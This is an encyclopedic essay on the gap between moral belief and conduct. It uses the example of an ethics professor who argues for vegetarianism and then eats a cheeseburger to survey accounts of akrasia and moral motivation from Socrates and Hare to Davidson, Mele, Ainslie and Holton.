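# The gap between what people believe they ought to do and what they do

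## What the gap between moral belief and conduct is

The gap between moral belief and conduct is the difference between what a person believes they morally ought to do and what they do. It is a subject in ethics and in moral psychology, which studies whether and how moral considerations motivate people. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato's Socrates denied that anyone who knows of a better course will keep following a worse one.

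In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2018) gives the example of Max, an ethics professor who teaches his students the arguments for and against vegetarianism. Max admits that the arguments in favour convince him that eating meat is morally bad, and he rebuts each objection his students raise. After class he goes to the cafeteria and eats a cheeseburger. Real ethicists may be similar. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, most ethicists rated eating meat as bad, but they were about as likely as other professors to have eaten it at their last dinner.

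Max knows the argument, nobody forces him to eat the burger, and he has not misled his students about what he thinks. He need not be a hypocrite either, if a hypocrite is someone who professes a standard, does not seriously try to meet it, and keeps up the appearance of meeting it. *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) retells the story with a professor named Diane. She tells her class that vegetarianism is not optional and then announces that she is going for a cheeseburger, so whatever else is wrong with her conduct, she deceives no one.

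### The moral ought and better judgment

Diane could also end her lecture by saying that ethics requires people to give up meat, and so much the worse for ethics. The remark is strange, but it is not a contradiction, because "ought" has two senses here. The moral ought covers what a person should do on moral grounds, before anyone counts their other reasons. A person's better judgment is their own verdict on what is best to do all things considered. ("Better" is a little misleading: the verdict may be a bad one.)

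Douglas Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, shows how what a person morally ought to do can differ from what they ought to do all things considered. A professor has promised to meet a student on Friday afternoon about a term paper but, when Friday comes, would rather take a nap. The professor ought to keep the appointment, both morally and all things considered, because a nap is a poor reason to break a promise. Now suppose the professor cracks a tooth just before the meeting. The pain is excruciating, an emergency clinic at the weekend would cost thousands of dollars more than the regular dentist would on Friday, and the professor can't warn the student. The promise still counts morally, but Portmore thinks the professor ought, all things considered, to go to the dentist.

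Schwitzgebel's story gives Max's moral verdict but not his overall judgment about what to do. Max may think that the burger is morally bad but that, on balance, he will have one because he is hungry and loves cheeseburgers. He then resembles Jimmy, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), who judges a bowl of dry cereal healthier than a chocolate mousse but orders the mousse. Jimmy's choice isn't puzzling, because health was only one of the things he cared about. Alternatively, Max may think that the burger is morally bad and that this settles the matter, but reach for it anyway. He acts against his better judgment only in this second case. If he does so freely and intentionally, he shows what philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia. In both cases, there is a gap between his moral belief and his conduct.

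Some philosophers would push Max towards the second version. Moral rationalism, as *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness* defines it, is the view that if morality requires an act, then that act is what there is most reason to do. If Max accepts this and thinks morality requires him to give up meat, he cannot treat ethics as one consideration among several. But in class he said only that eating meat is bad, which is a weaker claim. Portmore illustrates the difference with Mother's Day. He ought to send his mother flowers, but he must at least send a card, and he would be open to blame only if he didn't send the card. Max may likewise think that he ought to give up meat but isn't open to blame if he doesn't.

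Normative pluralists would say that the question about Max's overall verdict has no answer. In their view, there are facts about what he ought to do morally and what he ought to do out of self-interest, but no further fact about what he simply ought to do. Portmore objects that someone who knows both facts still has something left to work out, and that ordinary speakers mean the unqualified "ought" when they use the word. Allan Gibbard similarly says of an "ought" that is not specifically moral that asking what I ought to do seems just to be asking what to do. Max has to answer that question, even if he does so only by acting, as when he picks up a tray.

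### From belief to act

Several steps separate accepting an argument against eating a burger from not eating it. Amelie Rorty's 1980 account, which Christine Tappolet summarises in *Weakness of Will*, starts from Aristotle's picture of practical reasoning. A person accepts a general claim about what ought to be done, sees that it applies to the present circumstances, draws the conclusion and acts. Since people often decide to do something well before they do it, it helps to add an intention, which gives four steps: the general belief, the judgement about this case, the intention and the action.

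The gap can start with the belief itself. Rorty notes that people sometimes commit themselves to a general claim that conflicts with their own wider ends. Max may also hold his belief in too general a form to apply it to what he orders for lunch. It is easier to agree in a seminar that modern farming is indefensible than to agree that one must not order one's favorite dish.

Next, Max has to see this cheeseburger as a case of what he has just condemned. If he is hungry, he may instead tell himself that the animal is already dead, that the kitchen will throw out whatever it does not sell, and that one lunch will not change next week's order. Or he may not think of the morning's class. He also weighs his non-moral reasons at this step, so he can start from a sincere moral belief and, without any weakness of will, conclude that he should eat the burger.

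Suppose he concludes that he should skip it. He may never form an intention to do so, just as people conclude that they should see a dentist and never call one. Or he may form the intention and drop it when he smells the grill. If he formed it specifically to resist that smell, he has broken a resolution, which Richard Holton thinks is what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will.

In the last case, Max eats even though he still believes he shouldn't. An observer could not tell this case from the others, but Tappolet points out that only this kind of failure on Rorty's list, in which a person reaches the right conclusion and does not act on it, is akratic in the strict sense.

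The discussion so far assumes that Max's belief is true and firmly held, but it may be neither. In an example made famous by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but does not do it. His belief rests on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his own affection for Jim. Huck fails to act on his belief just as Max does, but readers are glad that he fails. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call such cases inverse akrasia, and Aristotle knew of a sophist's argument that folly combined with weakness of will is excellence. Only an outsider can defend Huck in this way, because he cannot plead that his belief is false while he still holds it. The same is true of Max, who has just spent an hour answering the objections.

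Doubt about a moral argument is different, because a person can act on it. An ethicist might reasonably trust common sense and tradition more than a clever argument, and so not live by the argument. Schwitzgebel imagines an anti-natalist, someone who argues that it is wrong to have children, who publishes in the journals and has three children of her own. He mentions this defence again in *One Reason to Walk the Walk* (2023), before arguing that the matter is less simple. If Max has adopted such a policy, he is not acting against his better judgment, which is to follow custom. But doubt does not automatically justify eating the burger. Suppose Max thinks the argument is sixty per cent likely to be sound. If he skips the burger, he risks a less enjoyable lunch, and if he eats it, he risks sharing in serious harm to an animal. Many people would think sixty per cent quite enough to act on.

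### Whether moral judgment moves people by itself

How puzzling Max seems depends partly on what we think a moral judgment is. Motivational internalism holds that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation. On this view, if Max sincerely judges that he morally ought to skip the burger, he feels at least some pull towards skipping it. Motivational externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They hold that the judgment moves Max only if he also has a desire, such as a desire to be moral, which most people have and some may lack.

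Max's lunch does not refute either side. Most internalists today claim only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, and Max's may have been weaker than his appetite. He would be a counterexample only if his judgment gave him no motivation at all. R. M. Hare defended a far stronger thesis, that people always do what they think they ought to do if they are able to, but most philosophers now accept that people can freely act against their judgment.

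Internalists have to explain people who seem unmoved by their own moral judgments. Externalists point to the amoralist, who makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them, and Danielle Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression in this context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a harder case for internalists. A woman judges that she ought to work for the sick and poor and does so for twenty years. Then she decides that she has done enough, and the judgment stops moving her, although she still makes it. She understands the words, she means them, and she is not ill. Some internalists reply that the amoralist uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Michael Smith restricts the thesis to people who are practically rational. Others say that the aid worker's earlier judgments, which did move her, provide the link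 between judgment and motivation. Each qualification makes internalism harder to distinguish from externalism.

Externalists have the opposite problem of explaining why motivation follows judgment so reliably. If Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic, and a friend then persuades her that it is permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. This is easy to explain if motivation comes with the judgment. An externalist needs a desire that makes Jones's motivation change with her opinions, and the obvious candidate is a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends and about fairness, and that caring only about doing the right thing as such would be a kind of fetish. Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that the two sorts of concern are compatible, because a desire to be moral can lead someone who judges that she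 should help to want to help, and that want can then motivate her on its own.

So an internalist will ask what overpowered Max's motivation, or whether he really made the judgment. An externalist can ask the same questions, but can also suppose that Max meant everything he said in class and did not much care.

### What causes the gap, and whether it is a failure

Asking why Max eats the burger is different from asking whether there is anything wrong with his eating it. Portmore's distinction between reasons that explain an action and reasons that justify it applies here. Lack of sleep may explain why someone snapped at a friend, but it does not count in favour of snapping.

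Suppose Max eats meat because the people around him do, which is close to Schwitzgebel's own explanation. Two critics who agree on this cause may still judge him differently. One may call him spineless, while the other thinks it sensible to keep in step with family and colleagues when one person's abstaining achieves so little. Two people may also agree that Max fails but disagree about whether his willpower failed or he persuaded himself that eating meat was acceptable.

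Admitting a moral failure leaves open how serious it is. In *Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist*, a utilitarian who eats meat grants that buying it is unjustified but still calls it no big deal, because the effort of giving it up might do far more good elsewhere, such as in raising money for effective charities. The essay compares this to staying up too late playing a computer game, which is plainly the wrong decision but not worth a major effort to change.

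The cause of the gap limits how people can judge Max. If he literally could not resist, few would blame him for eating, and if he never believed the argument, people would criticize him for being insincere in the classroom.

Psychologists can look for the cause of the gap without taking a view on the ethics of meat. Hunger, habit and the example of colleagues would explain Max's lunch just as well if there were nothing wrong with eating cheeseburgers. An ethical theory can condemn the meal without explaining why Max eats it. A utilitarian may weigh the animal's suffering against the diner's pleasure and conclude that Max should not eat the cheeseburger, but it doesn't follow that someone who accepts this reasoning will or won't eat one. Predicting that requires a psychological premise, such as that people care more about their own pleasures than about an animal's pain, and it is then this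 premise that explains the gap.

An ethical theory would explain the gap if its account of moral belief or moral goodness included a claim about what moves people, and if that claim gave us reason to expect people like Max. Aristotle's ethics may be such a theory. He thought that the purpose of studying ethics was to become good, and that this takes trained desires as well as sound arguments, so we should not be surprised when someone with only the arguments fails to become good. Such a theory has to fit the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues, whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral motivation, observe that theories of moral motivation make partly empirical claims about what beliefs, desires and emotions are and what they cause.

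Philosophers and psychologists have offered six main accounts of Max's case. Those who tie belief closely to action say he does not fully believe what he teaches. Those who see weakness of will say he believes it and judges that he should skip the burger, but freely eats it anyway. A virtue ethicist would say Max understands the argument but lacks the character that would make him want to live by it. Researchers who stress bias and self-deception suspect that his appetite has biased his reasoning, so that this particular burger seems all right by the time he reaches the counter. Others think he may have good enough reason to eat it even though it is morally bad, because a good life has room for more than morality. Schwitzgebel thinks Max is doing something somewhat bad, much as most people do, and should admit it or change.

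## The view that people who do not act do not fully believe

One response to Max is that if he really thought he should skip the cheeseburger, he would. Socrates defends a similar view in Plato's *Protagoras*. He starts from the common opinion that people often know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else because pleasure, pain, love or fear overcomes them. He says that people who think this treat knowledge like a slave that any other force can drag around. He tries to show that "being overcome by pleasure" cannot explain what they do.

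He first asks why anyone calls the pleasures of food, drink and sex bad. The reason must be that they later bring disease and poverty, which are painful, and not that they are pleasant. People also call military service and harsh medical treatment good, although both hurt, because they lead to security and health. He concludes that people have no measure of good and bad except pleasure and pain, added up over time.

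If so, "pleasant" and "good" name the same thing, and we can swap them. The common explanation then becomes that a man does something bad, knowing it is bad, because the good overcame him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good outweighed the bad. If it had, the man would have made no mistake, so "overcome" can only mean that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

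Plato's Socrates argues that a pleasure now differs from a pain later only in amount, and that a practised weigher would take nearness and distance into account. But near things look larger than they are. Someone who chooses wrongly because of this lacks the skill of measuring, so his mistake is a form of ignorance, or "ignorance in the highest degree" in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation. Socrates then extends the conclusion from knowledge to belief, saying that nobody who merely thinks a better action is open to him will do the worse one.

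The swap works only if pleasure is the sole good, and Protagoras says at first that some pleasant things are not good. If there are several kinds of good, a person might well choose a lesser good of one kind over a greater good of another, such as the taste of a burger over fairness to an animal. Socrates also assumes that people always choose whatever they judge to be greater, which he treats as obvious although it is very nearly the point in dispute. Aristotle complained that the conclusion conflicts with what we plainly see people do.

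Another reason the argument fits Max badly is that Socrates counts only the eater's own pains, while the animal suffers for Max's lunch. Max could measure his own pleasures perfectly and still order the burger. If he thinks the burger is best on balance, his action matches his belief, and Socrates has no gap to explain. The remark about distance is still useful. A burger on the counter may seem to matter more than an animal on a farm, and Max's judgment may change as he walks from the classroom to the counter.

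### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s without any claim about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will reconstructs his argument, which runs as follows when we apply it to lunch:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to skip the burger" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
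3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me skip the burger."
4. So "I ought to skip the burger" entails "Let me skip the burger", and anyone who assents to the judgment must assent to the command.
5. To assent sincerely to a command to oneself is to carry it out, if the time is now and one is physically and psychologically able to.
6. So someone who could skip the burger but eats it does not sincerely judge that he ought to skip it.

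Hare holds that, because of what "ought" means, people who do not act do not fully believe they ought to, so there could be no genuine counterexample. This is a stronger claim than saying that conduct is good evidence of what people think.

Hare explains apparent counterexamples to this view in two ways. Some people cannot do what they think they ought to do. His example is Medea, whom he considers helpless against her passions. Other people use "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense. When they say "I know I ought to", they mean only that most people, or the people whose opinions carry weight, would say they ought to.

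Psychological inability does not explain J. L. Austin's example in *A Plea for Excuses*. Austin, who is very partial to ice cream, is at a college high table where an ice-cream bombe has been divided into one segment per person. He takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he writes, and he blames Plato, and Aristotle after him, for confusing giving in to temptation with losing control. Max also shows no sign of losing control when he goes to the cafeteria and orders.

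Austin's diner alone does not refute Hare. Austin says only that the diner is "conceivably" going against his principles, so Hare could reply that the diner is in full control but doesn't really think he ought to leave the second segment. A counterexample requires someone who is both in control and sincere. Diane, who announces her cheeseburger at the end of her lecture, seems to be both. She argues for vegetarianism in her own voice and does not sound as if she is reporting a convention. Hare could still insist that her "ought" must be second-hand, but his only evidence would be her choice to eat a cheeseburger.

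Hare also argues against his critics that if "ought" has no special tie to action, then thinking an act best and not doing it should be no odder than thinking a stone the roundest nearby and picking up a different one. Yet people want an explanation for what Diane does, and they wouldn't want one for the choice of stone. Michael Bratman makes the related point that without such a tie, working out what would be best to do would bear on a person's decisions no more closely than working out what would be chic, and would matter only to people who happened to care about it.

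This is a good reason to think that there is some tie, but not that the tie never fails. A smoke alarm's function is to warn people of fires, but one with a flat battery is still a smoke alarm. Its silence during a fire is surprising because it is supposed to sound. A judgment about what one ought to do could likewise have the function of guiding conduct and usually do so, but sometimes fail. If so, Hare's second and fifth steps are too strong. Donald Davidson later looked for a theory that keeps the tie but allows for akratic action.

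### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Socrates and Hare both treat belief as something a person either has or lacks at the moment of acting. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks many cases fall in between. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. The idea comes from Gilbert Ryle, who gave the example of believing that the ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes this will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters.

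Someone can have some of these tendencies and lack others. Schwitzgebel says it is then not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. Similarly, there may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, and giving his height is more helpful.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, their good comments surprise her more than other students' do, and the bias affects her grading. It is fair to say that she believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but fairer to say that she doesn't if a black student wants to know whether to take her class. Schwitzgebel also uses himself as an example. He says that he values family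 over work, but he leaves home early, returns late, and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. He concludes that he "kind of" believes that family matters more.

Whether Max only "kind of" believes his own lecture depends on what he thinks, feels and does besides ordering meat for lunch. If he feels uneasy as he eats, is relieved when the cafeteria has only lentils, and votes for stricter farming laws, he fits most of the pattern of a believer, and the burger is a lapse. If he feels nothing, never thinks about animals outside the seminar room, and finds it odd when a colleague turns down the meat at a party, his belief amounts to little more than skill in defending an argument. Schwitzgebel accepts that only some cases of weakness of will involve in-between belief. The description is most helpful when a person falls short in many settings, and in their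 inferences and judgments as well as their actions.

Looking at the whole pattern also keeps the explanation from being circular. If eating the burger were the only sign that Max does not fully believe, his incomplete belief could hardly explain why he eats it. But if his incomplete belief also shows in what he feels, notices and infers, we can check for it separately.

The account applies less clearly to beliefs about right and wrong than to beliefs about ice. Internalists will say that believing an act is wrong includes at least a weak tendency not to do it. Externalists can count Max as a full believer so long as he argues, infers and criticizes people accordingly. A skater who would enjoy seeing others fall through the ice may not warn them, but he still believes that it is thin. Schwitzgebel allows for such excuses but points out that they must have a limit, since with enough of them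 we could credit anyone with any belief.

Tamar Gendler's account allows that Max may believe eating meat is wrong. She reserves the word "belief" for attitudes that respond to evidence and argument, and uses "alief" for automatic or habitual responses that do not. A man on a glass floor high above the ground believes it will hold him, but he has an alief that makes him tremble. On this account, Juliet believes in equality but has racist aliefs. Max may hold his belief while the smell of the grill sets off responses he acquired over years of eating burgers.

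Schwitzgebel thinks that this divides the mind too neatly. Habits often respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new lot, he may at once begin to walk the right way out of his office without thinking. Considered opinions, however, often fail to respond to evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their minds about racial equality if the evidence turned against it. He agrees with Gendler about the glass floor, but only because the man's trembling is a narrow exception to an otherwise complete pattern. Alief also seems to explain only part of what Max does. It could explain why the burger appeals to him, but not why he acts on that appeal, because choosing, ordering and paying for a burger are not automatic in the way that trembling is.

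Schwitzgebel admits that the dispute is partly about how to use the word "belief". He has a practical reason for his usage. If sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could take comfort in having the right beliefs about race or family without changing how they live. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he again argues that a demanding use of the word encourages people to examine themselves. That may be a good reason to use the word this way, but it is not evidence about what was going on in Max's mind at the counter.

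### Judgment and action as one process

Alternatively, Max's belief may change between the classroom and the cafeteria. Darrell Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, argues that people's confidence in a claim may depend heavily on context, so someone who professes that death is not bad may be much less sure of it when in danger. Schwitzgebel had objected to an earlier version of this view, arguing that Juliet can have a racist reaction and sincerely reject it at the same moment.

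The psychologist Ulas Kaplan goes further in *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* (2026). The paper treats judgment and action as a single developing process, in which motives such as duty and self-interest compete and cooperate from moment to moment. It applies this idea to an experiment that S. McNamee published in 1977, in which participants met someone in distress whom they could help by disrupting the experiment they had come for. Although 57% of participants did not help, 72% of all participants said in an interview afterwards that helping was the right thing to do. So even if everyone who helped was among the 72%, about half of those who did not help, or at least 29% of all participants, also said that helping was right.

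Many participants who did not help a person in need judged in an interview that helping was right. Psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, saw this as a gap between judgment and action, and reported that the gap was smaller at the higher stages, where more people helped. Kaplan says there was no gap, because the participants acted each time as they judged. On Kaplan's account, those who did not help judged at that moment that not helping was right, and many judged differently in the interview, which was a different situation. Kaplan suggests that self-interest is likely to be stronger when a person in need is asking for help than in an interview.

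The paper is theoretical and has no new data. We cannot tell from McNamee's figures whether Kaplan is right, because the interview came after the encounter. Some participants may have believed during the encounter that they should help but not done so, while others may have changed their minds only when the interviewer raised the question. Kaplan has no separate measure of what they judged at the time and infers it from their not helping, much as Hare would infer Diane's principles from her lunch.

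Researchers could try to measure it by asking some participants what they ought to do while the person in distress is still in front of them. If people act as they judge, few who say they ought to help should fail to help. A defender of Kaplan might reply that answering a question is a new action in a new context, and that the people who didn't help had changed their judgment again a moment later. But if that reply is always available, no result could count against the theory, and "they judged it right not to help" would mean only "they did not help". The claim that moral judgments vary with the situation is testable, but the claim that people always act as they judge, as Kaplan uses it here, only redescribes the data. It also has trouble explaining Diane, who states her moral judgment and her lunch plans almost together, leaving little time for her judgment to change.

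### Where the fault lies

If Max does not fully believe what he teaches, a lack of knowledge or conviction explains his failure, and his will need not be weak. Socrates would want him to learn to measure better. Hare would say that Max has no principle against eating meat, whatever he tells his students, so a critic should question his sincerity or argue against the principles he does act on.

Neither remedy seems likely to help someone who already knows the arguments and sincerely defends them. Schwitzgebel offers more help, because he thinks that sincerely declaring a belief commits a person to bringing the rest of their life into line with it. For the beliefs that matter most morally, he thinks this is slow and takes effort. On this view, Max may mean every word of his lecture and still be at fault for not having made that effort.

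The same approach explains Huckleberry Finn's behavior well. Perhaps Huck does not turn Jim in because he never fully believed that he should, and his conduct reflects a better opinion of Jim than his words do. But Huck also feels guilty about protecting Jim. Hare would have trouble explaining the guilt, since on his view Huck either could not help himself or was only repeating what other people think. Schwitzgebel can count the guilt as part of the pattern and say that Huck half believes he is doing wrong.

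## The gap as weakness of will

People who fail to do what they think right often explain it more simply, by saying that they knew perfectly well what to do and were weak. Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that this can be true even if, as Hare insisted, judging an act best is closely tied to doing it. He defined a weak-willed action as one that a person does intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to them and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

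Suppose the cafeteria serves lentil stew as well as burgers. Max shows weakness of will if he intentionally orders the burger while believing that he could order the stew and that the stew would be better, all things considered, including his hunger. If he picks up a beef burger thinking it is a bean burger, he does something he believes is wrong, but he isn't weak-willed, because he didn't choose beef intentionally.

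The definition does not mention morality or pleasure. In one of Davidson's examples, which Julia Haas retells in The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a man lying in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. So a person can show weakness of will by following a habit or a sense of duty, as well as by giving in to a craving.

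### Davidson's two principles

Davidson found it hard to see how anyone could meet his definition, because he also accepted two principles about judging, wanting and acting:

1. If a person wants to do A more than B, and believes they are free to do either, they will do A if they intentionally do either.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, they want to do A more than B.

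Suppose Max judges that the stew would be better than the burger. The second principle implies that he wants the stew more, and the first then implies that he will order the stew if he intentionally orders either. So it seems he can't intentionally order the burger while judging the stew better.

Davidson used "want" in a broad sense, in which someone who drags himself to a dull meeting out of duty wants, on the whole, to go. He thought that the obvious objection, that people often don't want to do what they think they should, relies on a narrower sense, in which people want only what they find attractive. Davidson found both principles persuasive on the broad reading, but he was also "absolutely certain" that people sometimes act against their better judgment. He therefore tried to show that the three claims are consistent.

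His solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in the definition but not in the principles. When Max thinks about lunch, he starts with judgments such as these:

- In light of the animal's suffering, the stew is better than the burger.
- In light of the taste, the burger is better than the stew.

Max can accept both judgments. If each one entailed a flat verdict about which lunch is better, he would contradict himself whenever he saw a reason for each lunch. Davidson concludes that such judgments only relate an option to a reason, and that no flat verdict follows from them. Max then judges that, in light of the suffering, the taste and everything else he can think of, the stew is better. This judgment includes more reasons, but it is still about what those reasons support. The flat judgment "The stew is better" doesn't mention reasons, and Davidson's principles apply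 only to flat judgments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to Hercule Poirot investigating a murder. Poirot can see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Max can likewise see that all his reasons favour the stew without concluding that the stew is better. But Max's position is stranger than Poirot's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* explain, Davidson later identified intentions with flat judgments, so if Max intends to eat the burger, he must have judged that the burger is better. He then holds two views:

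- In light of all my reasons, the stew is better.
- The burger is better.

These two judgments do not contradict each other, because the first is about what Max's reasons support and the second is about which lunch is better. Both principles also hold, since Max unconditionally judges the burger better, wants it more and eats it.

Davidson thinks that Max is irrational all the same. Max violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that a rational person does what they judge best in light of all their reasons, much as they believe whatever their total evidence supports. Max does have a reason to eat the burger, because it tastes good. But he has already weighed the taste against his other reasons and found that it does not outweigh them, so he has no reason to choose the burger over the stew. Davidson says that such a person finds "something essentially surd" in his own behaviour,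 meaning something he cannot make sense of. Davidson is criticising Max's rationality, not his morals. The man who gets up to brush his teeth is irrational in the same way.

### Bratman's objection

Michael Bratman objected that people can also act against a flat judgment. In his example, Sam is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for stopping are clearly stronger and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but that he is drinking anyway.

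Davidson has to say that Sam has judged only that his reasons support not drinking, and that he judges without qualification that drinking is better. But Sam states his conclusion against drinking without qualification, and nothing else in the story suggests that he judges drinking to be better. The same could be true of Max and the burger.

Henden (2004) raises further objections in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*. A guest at a party may accept another drink after deciding that he should go home. If someone asked him whether drinking was really better than going home, he would sincerely say no, and Davidson would have to tell him that he was wrong about his own judgment. The reasoning that Davidson attributes to him is also very strange. We would think someone mad if he accepted that, on all the evidence available, smoking probably causes cancer, and concluded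 from this that it probably doesn't. The guest, by contrast, seems to have reasoned properly and then not acted on his reasoning.

Davidson's distinction is still useful for describing how a person weighs conflicting reasons. But as an account of weakness, it leaves out people who have fully made up their minds, whose behavior most needs explaining. Sergio Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject the claim that weak-willed people flatly judge the worse option to be better. The evidence that Sam makes such a judgment is that he drinks, just as Hare's evidence that Diane does not mean what she says is that she eats the burger.

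One way to avoid the problem is to separate deciding from judging best. Henden reports another of Bratman's examples, in which a man can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home and thinks them equally good. He picks one and so intends to go there, but he doesn't judge it better. If intending to do something is not the same as judging it best, Max can flatly judge that the stew is better and still intend to eat the burger. Henden prefers to keep some evaluation in the decision, but he thinks a person may decide on an act because it seems good enough, without comparing it with the alternatives. Max might find the burger good enough even though he knows the stew is better.

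### The strength of a desire

Neither proposal explains why Max chooses the burger in particular. In *Weakness of the Will*, Alfred Mele (2005) offers an explanation that requires giving up Davidson's principle that people always want most what they judge best. Mele says that when we wonder what to do, we normally ask how good the things we want are, not how strongly we want them, and the answers can differ. A desire grows stronger when we could satisfy it soon, when its object is in front of us or vivid in our imagination, and when we dwell on its attractions. These things don't have to make the object seem more valuable. Max can smell the burgers but has never seen the farm, so he may want the burger more even though he judges the stew better.

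In one of Mele's examples, Alex is about to leave for prep school, and his friend Bob suggests that they become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex hates the idea of cutting himself, but he takes this into account and judges that it would be best to go ahead. He moves the knife towards his palm and stops as the blade comes close to his skin. He still believes it would be best to go ahead, and he is upset with himself for backing out. Later he tries again without looking, and succeeds. On the first attempt, his dislike of being cut grew stronger as the knife came near, but it was no better a reason to stop than it had been when he first weighed it.

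On this account, Sam can mean exactly what he says. Critics worry that the account makes him look like a victim of his desires, since a desire that moves a person far more than he thinks it should may seem like an alien force. Mele answers that few desires are irresistible, and that people can usually weaken a desire by attending to something else.

Another worry, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that theories of this kind make weakness too easy to understand. If wanting and judging can differ so readily, it is hard to see why Max's choice is any odder than that of Jimmy, who orders the mousse although he thinks cereal is healthier. Mele has a good answer here too. Jimmy acts only against his view of what is healthy, while Max acts against his own assessment of everything he cares about. Mele considers this irrational, but Max can do it without reaching the bizarre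 conclusion that Davidson attributes to him.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

George Ainslie's theory of discounting gives a more precise account of how nearness affects preferences. People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Ainslie thinks that its value falls steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that, following a curve called a hyperbola:

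V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. In this example, k is 1 and D is measured in days. The person can have either a reward of 4 units or one of 10 units that comes six days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value now of the 4 units | Value now of the 10 units |
|---|---|---|
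| 10 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 10/17 = 0.59 |
| 3 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| 0 | 4/1 = 4.00 | 10/7 = 1.43 |

Ten days ahead, the person prefers to wait for the larger reward. With three days to go, the two are worth the same to them, and after that they prefer the smaller one. Their preference changes without any new information about either reward, because the extra six days matter more when they could have something at once. If the person instead took ten per cent off a reward's value for each day of delay, the larger reward would be worth about a third more than the smaller one throughout, and their preference would never reverse.

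The formula fits someone who plans on Monday to skip the burger the following week and then orders it when the time comes. But this person never acts against their present preference, because their preference has changed by the time they order. Nora Heinzelmann makes a similar point in the Brains Blog discussion. The model comes from economics, which assumes that people choose what they prefer and prefer what they value more. Heinzelmann imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really rather have a good night's sleep. The model cannot account for her unless she is ordering half-heartedly or does not mean what she says.

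Weakness of will in Davidson's sense requires a conflict at one moment. Ainslie's curve can produce one if we apply Mele's distinction and take the curve to describe how strongly a person wants each reward. If their judgment of which is better stays as it was ten days earlier, then at the counter they will want the burger more while still judging the stew better. But their judgment might change along with their desire, and the formula doesn't determine whether it does.

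The formula also compares rewards that go to the same person, but much of morality concerns other people and animals. Max will not feel the animal's suffering later. Discounting explains his choice of lunch only if he expects to benefit from acting well, such as by having a clear conscience or not having to admit to his students that he ate another burger.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton ties weakness of will to broken plans. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) describes a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but has not given it up. He is akratic, because he acts against his own judgment, but Holton thinks weakness of will requires more. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and has given in each time to a rare steak. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop and never will, Holton finds his behaviour very odd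 and even culpable, but would not call it weakness.

The second man lacks a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat inclinations they expect to have later. A person is weak-willed when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of those inclinations. The definition includes "unreasonably" because some resolutions are silly. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like isn't weak if he takes a drink after the first day. The inclination must also be one the resolution was meant to defeat. If Max resolves not to give in to the smell of the grill, and then eats meat at a friend's house to avoid offending her, he has changed his plans, but not because of the temptation he was guarding against.

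Holton's account covers people whom Davidson's definition leaves out. *Reconsidering Resolutions*, by Liberman, quotes Holton's remark that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement". If the smell of the grill persuades Max that one burger is fine after all, he no longer thinks the stew is better, so he isn't acting against his present judgment when he eats the burger. But if he had resolved to resist that temptation, he is still weak-willed on Holton's account. The same is true of someone whose preferences reverse in the way Ainslie describes.

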